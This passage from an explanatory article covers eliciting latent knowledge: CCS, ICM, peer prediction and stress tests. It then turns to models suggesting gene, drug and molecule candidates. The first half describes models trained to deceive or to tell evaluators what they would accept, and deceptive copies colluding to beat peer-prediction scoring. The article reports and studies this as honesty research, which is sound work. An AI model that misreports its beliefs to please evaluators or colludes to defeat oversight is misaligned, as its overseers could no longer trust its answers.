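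A technique that fails on these test beds will therefore probably fail against a more capable deceiver, but because the test is easy, success is only weak evidence that the technique would work on one. Cooney's results with models trained to hold hidden beliefs, described earlier, support the same conclusion. Failing to elicit a fact is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't know it. An auditor who had only instructed the 8B Qwen model to be accurate would have recovered 27% of the reference facts and had no way to tell that the model could state 73%.

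## Can knowledge that people cannot check be elicited?

Casademunt and colleagues had a list of reference facts, so they could measure how much the censored Qwen models withheld. People will also want answers that nobody can check, such as whether a program contains a flaw too subtle for any engineer to find. Developers can grade a model only on questions whose answers they can check, so they have to hope that training on those questions also makes the model honest about the rest. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

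A training method solves ELK if it produces a capable model that reports what it believes, including about things its trainers can't observe. This is hard because two very different models can get full marks in training. One gives its best guess about the world and the other predicts which answer the evaluators would accept, so their answers differ only where the evaluators are wrong.

### The weather reporter

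*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an AI that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about these measurements. No instrument records whether the sun was shining. The model may be able to infer this from the measurements, but the developers can't check its answer.

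A variation on one of their examples shows how the two kinds of model differ. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, and the developers trust the report.

| | Gauge works | Gauge is jammed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual wind | Strong | Strong |
| Wind in the report | Strong | None |
| Model that reports its best guess | "Strong" | "Strong", if the other measurements suggest it |
| Model that predicts the evaluators | "Strong" | "None" |

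If every training report comes from a working gauge, both models get perfect scores. Including reports from jammed gauges would make the problem worse, because the developers would reward the answer "None". Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, any model that maximises its reward will give the evaluators' answer instead of its own best guess. Random mistakes do less harm because a model can't predict them, so an honest answer may still have the highest expected reward.

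Their impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It assumes that the training method might produce any model that performs optimally in training. Such a method can't guarantee an honest model.

The proof compares two scoring rules. One rewards the answer most likely to be true given what the model observes, and the other rewards the answer that matches the evaluators'. On the training data, both rules favour the same behaviour. A model that follows the second rule everywhere therefore performs optimally in training, so an indifferent method might produce it. That model will give wrong answers wherever the evaluators are wrong.

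The theorem relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, for reasons that nobody fully understands, and they might favour honest models. The theorem gives no probabilities, so it is compatible with a method that produces an honest model 99% of the time or 1% of the time. It also doesn't rule out methods that use information beyond the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using a model's internals to provide feedback, although this would need a way to distinguish the model's beliefs from its predictions about the evaluators.

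In other respects, the theorem makes the problem easier than it is. It assumes that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, so that "sunshine" means the same to both. A very advanced model might have no concept that matches the question. Under the same assumption, Friedl and colleagues prove that if a model is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers will be true, so in those cases solving ELK would provide facts as well as the model's beliefs.

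### Searching for consistency

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and this constraint might help to find the truth without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used this idea in a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text that ended in "Yes" and another that ended in "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove its effect on the activations, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true, without using labels for which answers were right.

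If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of p and the "No" text a probability of q, its loss on that question is

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

Training minimises the average loss. The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the confidence term on the right penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Here are four possible results for the question "Did Oasis play its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

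| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The top and bottom rows have the same loss, although they contain opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored CCS using whichever assignment of true and false was more accurate, which requires labels. They also describe a way to identify the true group that, in principle, doesn't need labels.

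Across five early models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on correct answers was right 83.7% of the time. When the researchers tried to mislead the models by beginning the prompt with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. These prompts mostly didn't mislead the other models.

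### Why consistency is not enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any property a question either has or lacks can satisfy the same loss perfectly, even if it is unrelated to truth. For example, suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe's answer about Oasis depends only on whether the number of letters in the question is even or odd.

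The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which they asked whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. Others didn't, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

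In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of Alice, a fictional expert on reviews, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. But the prompt stressed that everyone copied Alice's answers, and a model trained to follow instructions needed even heavier emphasis to show the effect as clearly, so a passing mention of someone's view might not mislead a probe.

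The Alice result matters for ELK because the evaluators' opinions are consistent too. If they would accept "Yes", they would reject "No". So a probe trained for consistency could learn to detect what the evaluators think. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that rely on consistency to have similar problems. They also note an earlier finding that a standard statistical method, which finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most, is about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. The consistency term may therefore have contributed little to the original results.

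### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses more of what a model has learned. ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels that predict one another and don't contradict one another. The researchers then train the model on those labels.

To score a set of labels, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, multiplies the total by a constant, and subtracts a penalty for contradictions. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

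- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking software tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logarithms | Contradictory pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
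| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

Labelling everything true gives the most predictable labels, so ICM also has to account for contradictions. The other two sets have no contradictions, but the correct one scores higher because the model has learned what "harmless" means. CCS has no equivalent way to tell true from false.

Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search continues.

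The table compares the accuracy of CCS probes with that of Llama 3.1 models trained on ICM's labels or on labels supplied with the data. For GSM8K, the task is to judge proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. For Alpaca, it is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
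| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Each supplied label for Alpaca was a single crowdworker's judgement, so better labels were possible. In another test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right about 60% of the time, while Llama reached 80% with ICM's labels, about the same as with correct ones. This test is the closest to the ELK problem because the model was much better at the task than the human judges. The researchers could still check its answers because the bloggers had stated their gender.

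They also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Claude-based model did the scoring, so the result partly measures agreement with that model's standards.

ICM can find only concepts that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked only which poem was better, without revealing the preference, and ICM did no better than chance. In a shorter account, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to describe the task, because the method gives them limited control over the resulting model.

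*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the success of ICM and similar methods, concluding that they work when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generated the data. That condition is doubtful wherever people have repeatedly written down the same mistake, because statements of a popular misconception can predict one another as well as true statements do.

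### Simpler methods and a failed replication

ICM's good results may be due more to easy tests than to its search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same data in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). In one, called bootstrapping, the model labels some questions without help, and the researchers use those labels as examples in the prompt for the next round. Two rounds of bootstrapping nearly matched ICM on most of the tests.

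Even four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, compared with no examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example did almost as well as a prompt full of correctly labelled ones. Much of the improvement must therefore come from showing these untuned models what the task looks like, rather than from uncovering hidden knowledge.

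The comparison with correct labels also depended on small training sets of under 3,000 examples. With more than ten times as many examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about another 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to between 50 and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale.

They also failed to reproduce ICM's results with its published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had finished labelling 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Other researchers reported similar problems. Wen and colleagues say that one member of their team independently replicated their findings with different code and a different model, so the method may work but depend on details that the published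 version doesn't include.

Part of the TruthfulQA result may have a simpler explanation. The consistency check used information about which answers to a question were both true or both false, so recognising one obviously false answer could be enough to identify several others as false. ICM also requires a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples using a model with 70 billion weights took hours on four high-end chips, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

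### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach is to train a probe or a model on correct labels for easy questions only and hope that it also works on harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. In the probe experiments described earlier, the approach worked fairly well on the quirky models but often failed in Poulis and colleagues' tests.

Correct labels don't remove the central ambiguity in ELK. Friedl and colleagues imagine an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes on the training examples. A model trained on these labels could learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. The difference would appear only when the code contained a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

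### Three stress tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches under conditions likely in real use but missing from the usual benchmarks. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion weights, with no training after pre-training. The methods included CCS, bootstrapping, and a probe trained on easy statements that one number is larger than another.

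Some of the tests added a prominent feature that the methods could detect instead of truth. In one, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem after reading that a professor favoured a randomly chosen answer. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually made a difference of less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually made less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model.

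Political statements caused a bigger problem. The researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only methods that avoided this combined many probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations. In another dataset, the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapping tracked whether the comments were toxic at least about as well as whether they were explicit.

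Other tests used unbalanced training data. CCS assumes a balanced mixture, but someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. If every claim in the training data is true, every text ending in "Yes" is true, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation can also subtract the signal for truth. On mathematics, CCS got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But it did as well as usual, or better, when they were all wrong, which this reasoning doesn't explain.

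The researchers also trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, and tested whether the methods could pick out malicious ones. No method that used this training data had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained only on number comparisons reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. The 0.87 is surprisingly good, since Garg showed that simple wording cues reveal which number comparisons are true. But someone without labels couldn't have known which result to expect.

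In the remaining test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would give strong scores to the solutions and neutral ones to the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. A method that treated both kinds of claim alike would score 50%, and an ideal one would approach 100%. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60%, even though some ranked the solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapping eventually labelled all the politically liberal answers correct.

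No method did reliably well on all three kinds of test. The team tried combining many unsupervised probes, and training a single probe on both easy labels and the CCS loss. Both helped in some cases, but not consistently. They also tried the method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which is designed to stop CCS from finding prominent features other than truth. It made no appreciable difference in the test with the professor.

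These failures don't rule out every unsupervised method. Canavan and colleagues didn't test any that fine-tune the model, as ICM does, and they required models to answer immediately, without reasoning. Mixing mathematics with political opinions is also artificial, and some methods failed only because they learned to tell the two apart. Newer models may be more robust, but this isn't certain, since a stronger model could also represent human opinions more clearly.

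### Peer prediction

Comparing several answers may make it possible to reward honesty even when nobody can check an answer directly. Economists developed one such method, peer prediction, for surveys and crowdsourcing, where an organiser wants truthful reports but can't verify them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models. The adapted method scores an answer by how much it helps a separate model, called the expert, to predict the answers of others.

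Suppose the expert gives another participant's answer a probability of 0.2, then raises the probability to 0.6 after reading the answer under evaluation. The score is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = 1.10. If the answer had misled the expert into lowering the probability to 0.1, the score would have been −0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict others' mistakes, but someone who doesn't can't predict a better answer.

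The method rests on a theorem from economics. If all the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, provided there are enough of them and they come from the same population. Neither result protects against groups that lie together. Both concern only honesty, so the method would not correct a misconception that every participant sincerely holds.

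In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction scores to choose better and worse answers for retraining it. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million weights. Asking a model with 7 billion weights to judge the answers directly worked less well.

Small experts can be effective because they have to rely on the other answers. A strong expert can often work out the answer itself, so an honest participant's answer adds little. Qiu and colleagues found that direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

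The results for correctness are weaker than those for deliberate deception. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion weights and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. A developer therefore has to choose the right expert, and Qiu and colleagues recommend using tasks with known answers to do this. The method then relies partly on labels, which it was supposed to avoid.

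Peer prediction also did worst on questions that depend on stored facts. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The scores covered each model's full reasoning, usually 300 to 1,000 words, so the final answer had little influence on them. Scoring the full reasoning suits long proofs better than factual questions, such as one about a band's first gig.

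Collusion is another weakness. In a group of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Real groups could contain more deceptive participants than the method can tolerate, because copies of one model might easily all deceive in the same way.

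Even a perfect scoring rule would leave part of ELK unsolved. Friedl and colleagues point out that such a mechanism gives participants a reason to be honest only while it rewards them. ELK requires a model that stays honest in ordinary use, when nobody is scoring its answers.

### Failures that nobody notices

Unsupervised elicitation may fail without anyone noticing, because people would use it on questions where they have no answers to compare with its results. Shrivastava and colleagues could see the accuracy of ICM's labels fall from 75% to 46% only because they had the correct labels. Without those, they would not have known when to stop the search or that its final labels were worse than guesses.

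Good results on ordinary benchmarks give little assurance that a method will work in use. A method could do well on balanced sets of mathematics problems but sort claims in use by political leaning instead of truth. Its labels would still be confident and largely consistent, and they might look especially convincing to anyone who shared the politics. Canavan and colleagues worry about using such methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The detector could miss every case until one caused a disaster.

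They recommend testing methods on data that reproduces the difficulties of the intended use. For ELK, the most informative questions would be ones that the evaluators get wrong but someone else can answer. The blog posts are an example, since the bloggers' statements showed where the human judges had erred. Suppose a developer trained a model on the judges' labels. If the model then agreed with the judges on the posts they had got wrong, it would probably have learned to predict their labels. If it gave the correct answers, that would be some evidence that it reports what it believes, though only for questions of that kind.

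People can also wait until an answer can be checked. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Developers could likewise record a model's answers to open questions and grade them when new evidence arrives, provided that the model had no access to that evidence. This could take years, and it would work only for questions that someone eventually settles.

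## Can a model's knowledge supply good candidates for scientific experiments?

Developers may have to wait years for the evidence that settles an open question, but a laboratory can sometimes produce it in weeks. For example, if nobody knows whether switching off a particular gene changes how much of a protein a cell makes, biologists can switch it off and measure the protein. A model can help by proposing or ranking candidates to test, which may be genes, drugs or materials. Researchers then test the candidates. A candidate that shows the effect they want is a hit, and the hit rate is the share of tested candidates that are hits.

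### What a wrong suggestion costs

Suppose a laboratory can test 640 of about 18,000 genes, and 654 of them would be hits. Random picks would find about 640 × 654/18,000 = 23 hits, or one for every 28 tests. Picks from a model with a hit rate of 9% would find about 59, or one for every 11 tests, even though about nine out of ten suggestions were wrong. Each wrong suggestion wastes only one test, so good ranking matters more here than calibration.

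Wrong suggestions matter more when checks are expensive or unreliable. If every test were a clinical trial, ten failures for each success would cost too much and could harm patients. Unreliable checks let wrong suggestions through. In *CADS*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated a screen of 6,000 genes in which errors inflated about 10% of the readings. A standard statistical method accepted an average of 507 real hits and 301 false ones, while a more cautious method accepted 246 real hits and almost no false ones.

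Language models seem suited to suggesting experiments partly because they might connect findings from separate papers. The information scientist Don Swanson made such a connection in 1986. He noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that blood is unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers. No paper connected the two, so Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. A model trained on both sets of papers might make such a connection without anyone searching for it. It would have to recall both facts, however, and models often fail to recall facts that few people write about.

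In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) built a modern version of Swanson's problem. They used three biological databases to find 550 chains of known facts, each linking an enzyme to a rare disease. For 94.5% of the chains, a literature search found no established link between the enzyme and the disease. Six language models then wrote hypotheses about how the enzyme might affect the disease, and other language models scored them. Hypotheses averaged 16.7 points out of 25 when the model had seen only the enzyme and the disease, and about 15 when it had seen the whole chain. But seeing the chain made the models' claims more proportionate to the evidence, and this advantage shrank when the researchers shuffled the intermediate steps. A high score can therefore mean that the model had more freedom to write something persuasive, which is a good reason to judge hypotheses by experiment.

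### The gene-knockout benchmark

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether models choose experiments well and learn from the results. It used the agent from *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024), which prompts a model to choose genes and costs about 50 to 60 cents in model fees per trial. Biologists had already measured the effect of disrupting each of more than 18,000 genes in five screens, so the researchers could look up every result. In each of five rounds, the model picked 128 genes, 640 in total, and then saw which were hits.

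The IL2 and IFNG screens measured production of two immune signalling proteins. The Carnevale screen looked for genes that help T cells resist the signals tumours use to suppress them. Sanchez measured levels of tau, a protein in neurons, and Sanchez Down counted only reductions.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the results among the tested genes before showing them to the model. A model that learns from results should do worse with shuffled ones. The table gives average hits, rounded to whole numbers.

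| Method | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 24 | 26 | 35 | 32 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 79 | 44 | 32 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scrambled feedback | 58 | 79 | 42 | 34 | 58 |
| Gaussian process | 148 | 23 | 22 | 28 | 30 |

Claude found 2.5 to 3 times as many hits as expected by chance on the two immune screens, probably because many papers discuss the genes involved. It did no better than chance on the Sanchez screen. The agent's developers had reported 61 hits on that screen, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result with the public code, possibly because the model had since changed. Scrambling the feedback made almost no difference on most screens, so Claude's success came from what it already knew.

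A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts an untested candidate's result from the results of similar candidates and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The researchers measured similarity using embeddings from small language models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a gene, and similar genes usually get similar numbers. On IL2, the Gaussian process found 148 hits, while Llama 3.1 8B found 39 when it chose genes itself. The embeddings apparently contained useful information that the small model didn't use when choosing genes, although the Gaussian process also made better use of the experimental results.

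However, the Gaussian process did slightly worse than chance on the four screens other than IL2. Its published results for Llama and Qwen embeddings are also identical to one decimal place on all five screens. Two different sets of embeddings are unlikely to produce the same averages, so one set of results may be a copying error.

### Letting the model choose where to look

Gupta and colleagues also tried a hybrid method. In each round, the model named only five genes, called seeds, and a program tested the genes most similar to them. The program measured similarity using data on which genes different cancer cells need to survive. They compared Claude 4 Sonnet's seeds with random seeds, and with a linear method that used the same similarity data but no language model. The linear method fitted a simple formula to the results so far and favoured genes whose predicted results were high or very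 uncertain.

| Method | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random seeds and their neighbours | 76 | 54 | 45 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude's seeds and their neighbours | 179 | 95 | 68 | 64 | 47 |
| Linear method | 110 | 98 | 51 | 75 | 87 |

Claude's seeds beat random ones on every screen, so its knowledge did contribute. The linear method still won on three of the five.

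A published transcript of one IL2 run shows how the hybrid can succeed with little reasoning by the model. The model began with five genes from different pathways, and 13 of the genes in the first batch were hits. For the second round, it named the first five hits on the list it was given. One was RPL4, which helps build the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins. The second batch contained more than 50 new hits, many of them other ribosome genes.

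Most cells need working ribosomes, so disrupting ribosomal genes may change many measurements at once. Such a gene counts as a hit on IL2 but might be a poor starting point for a drug that should affect only one immune protein. A benchmark that counts all hits equally can't distinguish these genes from ones that affect IL2 more specifically.

The researchers also tested molecules. In a search for high ionisation energies among 11,565 molecules from a materials database, the hybrid with Claude 4 Sonnet found 190 hits, random choice found 78, and the linear method found 283. The linear method also did better on solubility in water, but Claude's hybrid beat it by a few hits on a smaller set of molecules. Gupta and colleagues expected models to know less about molecules than about genes. There are only about 20,000 human protein-coding genes, but perhaps 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules, nearly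 all of which have never been described.

### Do newer models learn from the results?

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Gupta and colleagues, found that a newer model does learn from feedback. The study used microscope images of cells from about 8,000 gene knockouts. For each of ten visual features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked 1,000 genes over ten rounds. A gene counted as a hit if knocking it out significantly changed that feature.

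| What the model saw | Average hits |
| --- | --- |
| No results | 20.4 |
| Scrambled results | 18.4 |
| True results | 29.3 |
| True results with more detail, plus its own list of hypotheses | 31.4 |
| Random choice, for comparison | 11.0 |

When given true results, the model could find the gene for one protein in a group that works together, then test the genes for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only about two more hits with feedback, which could be due to chance. About 45% of the genes it proposed were missing from the library of available knockouts, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6, and the software replaced the missing genes with random ones. Older models may therefore have learned something from the results but failed to act on it.

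The software also helped the model spot patterns by listing the most common opening letters in the names of the hits. Related genes often share these letters, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt rather than the model's own reasoning.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, which was run at the biotechnology company Genentech. The researchers tested current models on 20 screens published after 2021, each covering about 20,000 genes. Every method could request 1,000 genes over ten rounds.

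| Method | Share of all hits found |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 4.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues' hybrid | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without results | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with results | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with results | 25.2% |

Feedback helped, but Gemini had about 90% of its advantage over chance without feedback. The older hybrid now does much worse than asking a strong model for genes, possibly because naming a few seeds uses less of the model's knowledge than naming 100 genes.

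These figures probably overstate what a laboratory should expect from a new screen. Edwards and colleagues included only screens on which the best language model had done noticeably better than chance in an earlier benchmark. Screens like Sanchez, where Claude did no better than chance, might not have qualified. The biologists had also published their results before the models' training ended, so some of the answers may have been in the training text.

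A high total number of hits also doesn't show how much the model contributed. Chen and colleagues ran the same simulated screen with and without Qwen 2.5 7B. Without the model, the program's other rules found an average of 2.60 hits that passed the cautious statistical test. With the model, the average was 2.95, but the model's picks had displaced some of the program's own, and the other rules found only 0.80 of those hits. Counting the hits from the model's picks would therefore put its contribution at 2.15, when it had raised the total by only 0.35, with an uncertainty range that included zero. When the prompt listed the genes already tested, the model's contribution rose to 2.90 in the first 20 runs, but a replication with 50 runs didn't reproduce this gain.

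*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) made a similar comparison for proteins, and its results suggest that a strong model can know a lot of biology and still add little to a good procedure. Claude Opus 5 adjusted a procedure for choosing which protein variants to measure and predicting the results for the others. Over 36 sets of measurements, the predictions were scored on how well they ranked the variants. They scored 0.590 with Opus 5's adjustments, 0.597 with random adjustments, and 0.603 with no adjustments. On a harder test with parts of the protein that the procedure hadn't measured, Opus 5's adjustments did slightly better than random ones, at 0.461 against 0.439.

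### Using a model's estimate as a prior

Scientists can also use a model's knowledge without letting the model choose the experiments. They can ask the model for a numerical estimate and use it as a prior, a starting belief that they update with data.

Suppose a team asks what share of ribosome genes affect IL-2, and the model estimates 30%. The team gives this estimate the same weight as ten tests, as if 3 of 10 genes had been hits. It then tests five ribosome genes and finds four hits. The updated estimate is (3 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 47%, compared with 80% from the five tests alone.

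If the model had estimated 2%, the updated figure would be (0.2 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 28%, and the team might wrongly move on to other genes. After 50 tests with 40 hits, the original estimate would give 72% and the 2% estimate would give 67%. The prior therefore has the most effect, for better or worse, when data are scarce. The team has to decide how much weight to give the estimate, and the model's record on similar questions is a better guide than its stated confidence.

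Edwards and colleagues' best method works on the same principle, although it doesn't calculate a formal prior. A language model chooses the genes for the first three rounds, when there are few results to learn from. AssayFormer, a smaller model trained on 1,349 past screens, chooses them in later rounds. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, the combination found 27.7% of the hits, compared with 24.6% for Gemini alone and 23.2% for AssayFormer alone.

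Gemini found many hits early but then slowed down, and its picks within each screen came from a narrower range of biological pathways than AssayFormer's. AssayFormer started more slowly but improved as results came in. Training it on more past screens improved its performance, with no sign of levelling off, while making the model larger helped little. Laboratories that want better candidates may therefore gain more from sharing the results of completed screens than from training a larger specialist model.

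### Candidates that reached the laboratory

All the gene screens above reused old results. Studies that tested a model's suggestions in new experiments are rarer and usually much smaller. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might work together against a breast cancer cell line while affecting ordinary breast cells less. Three of the 12 pairs they tested had better synergy scores than the positive controls. GPT-4 then proposed four more pairs based on these results, and three of those also showed synergy.

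Whether 3 out of 12 is impressive depends on how often arbitrary pairs of approved drugs would succeed. If 5% of such pairs would, chance alone would produce three or more successes about 2% of the time, but if 20% would, that figure rises to 44%. The positive controls show that the successful pairs had a worthwhile effect, but measuring how much GPT-4 improved the hit rate would require a comparison group of randomly chosen pairs. The second round's criterion was also easier to meet, since it required a positive synergy score rather than one above the controls. All of these results come from cells in a dish, and many drugs that work there later fail in patients.

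Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse described a more automated system, Robin, in *Nature* in May 2026. Its agents searched the literature, proposed drugs and analysed the results of experiments that people carried out. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma. In the laboratory, ripasudil made cultured retinal cells take up more debris, which might slow the disease. The result is promising, but it is a single lead, and no patient had received the drug for this purpose.

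Robin's success is also weak evidence about what a model knows, because the system could look up papers. A candidate might come from facts in the model's weights, from text it has just read, from reasoning that combines the two, or from a specialist model trained on measurements. To find out how much recall contributes, researchers would have to run the same system with and without its search tools and test both sets of candidates.

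*An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model plays only a small part. When a genetic study links a stretch of DNA to a disease, it often isn't clear which nearby gene is responsible. The pipeline collects evidence from databases and ranks the possible genes, and the model may then change the ranking. The model kept the original first choice in 86% of decisions. When the search had found the reference gene, about 85% of the model's changes selected that gene, and the model never overturned a correct choice. The model may still have recalled some of the reference genes from its training.

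### Reading findings from a scientific model

A specialist model may contain patterns that nobody has described, and researchers can look for these directly instead of asking the model for candidates. Edwards and colleagues added one gene at a time to AssayFormer's list of known hits and recorded how its scores for other genes changed. Adding MYC, a gene that drives many cancers, raised the scores of SMU1 and PRPF4, two genes involved in processing RNA. The databases the researchers checked didn't list either gene's pairing with MYC, but earlier experiments had shown that cancers driven by MYC depend on this kind of RNA processing.

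The influence between two genes often depended on the direction. For example, adding MDM2 raised the score of PFDN4, while adding PFDN4 lowered the score of MDM2. Edwards and colleagues present these patterns as suggestions for further study, since they describe how the model makes decisions and not necessarily how cells work. They chose some of their examples because the literature supported them, and biologists can often find a plausible explanation for a link between two genes after the fact. A fairer test would be to choose the strongest patterns in advance and check them all in the laboratory.

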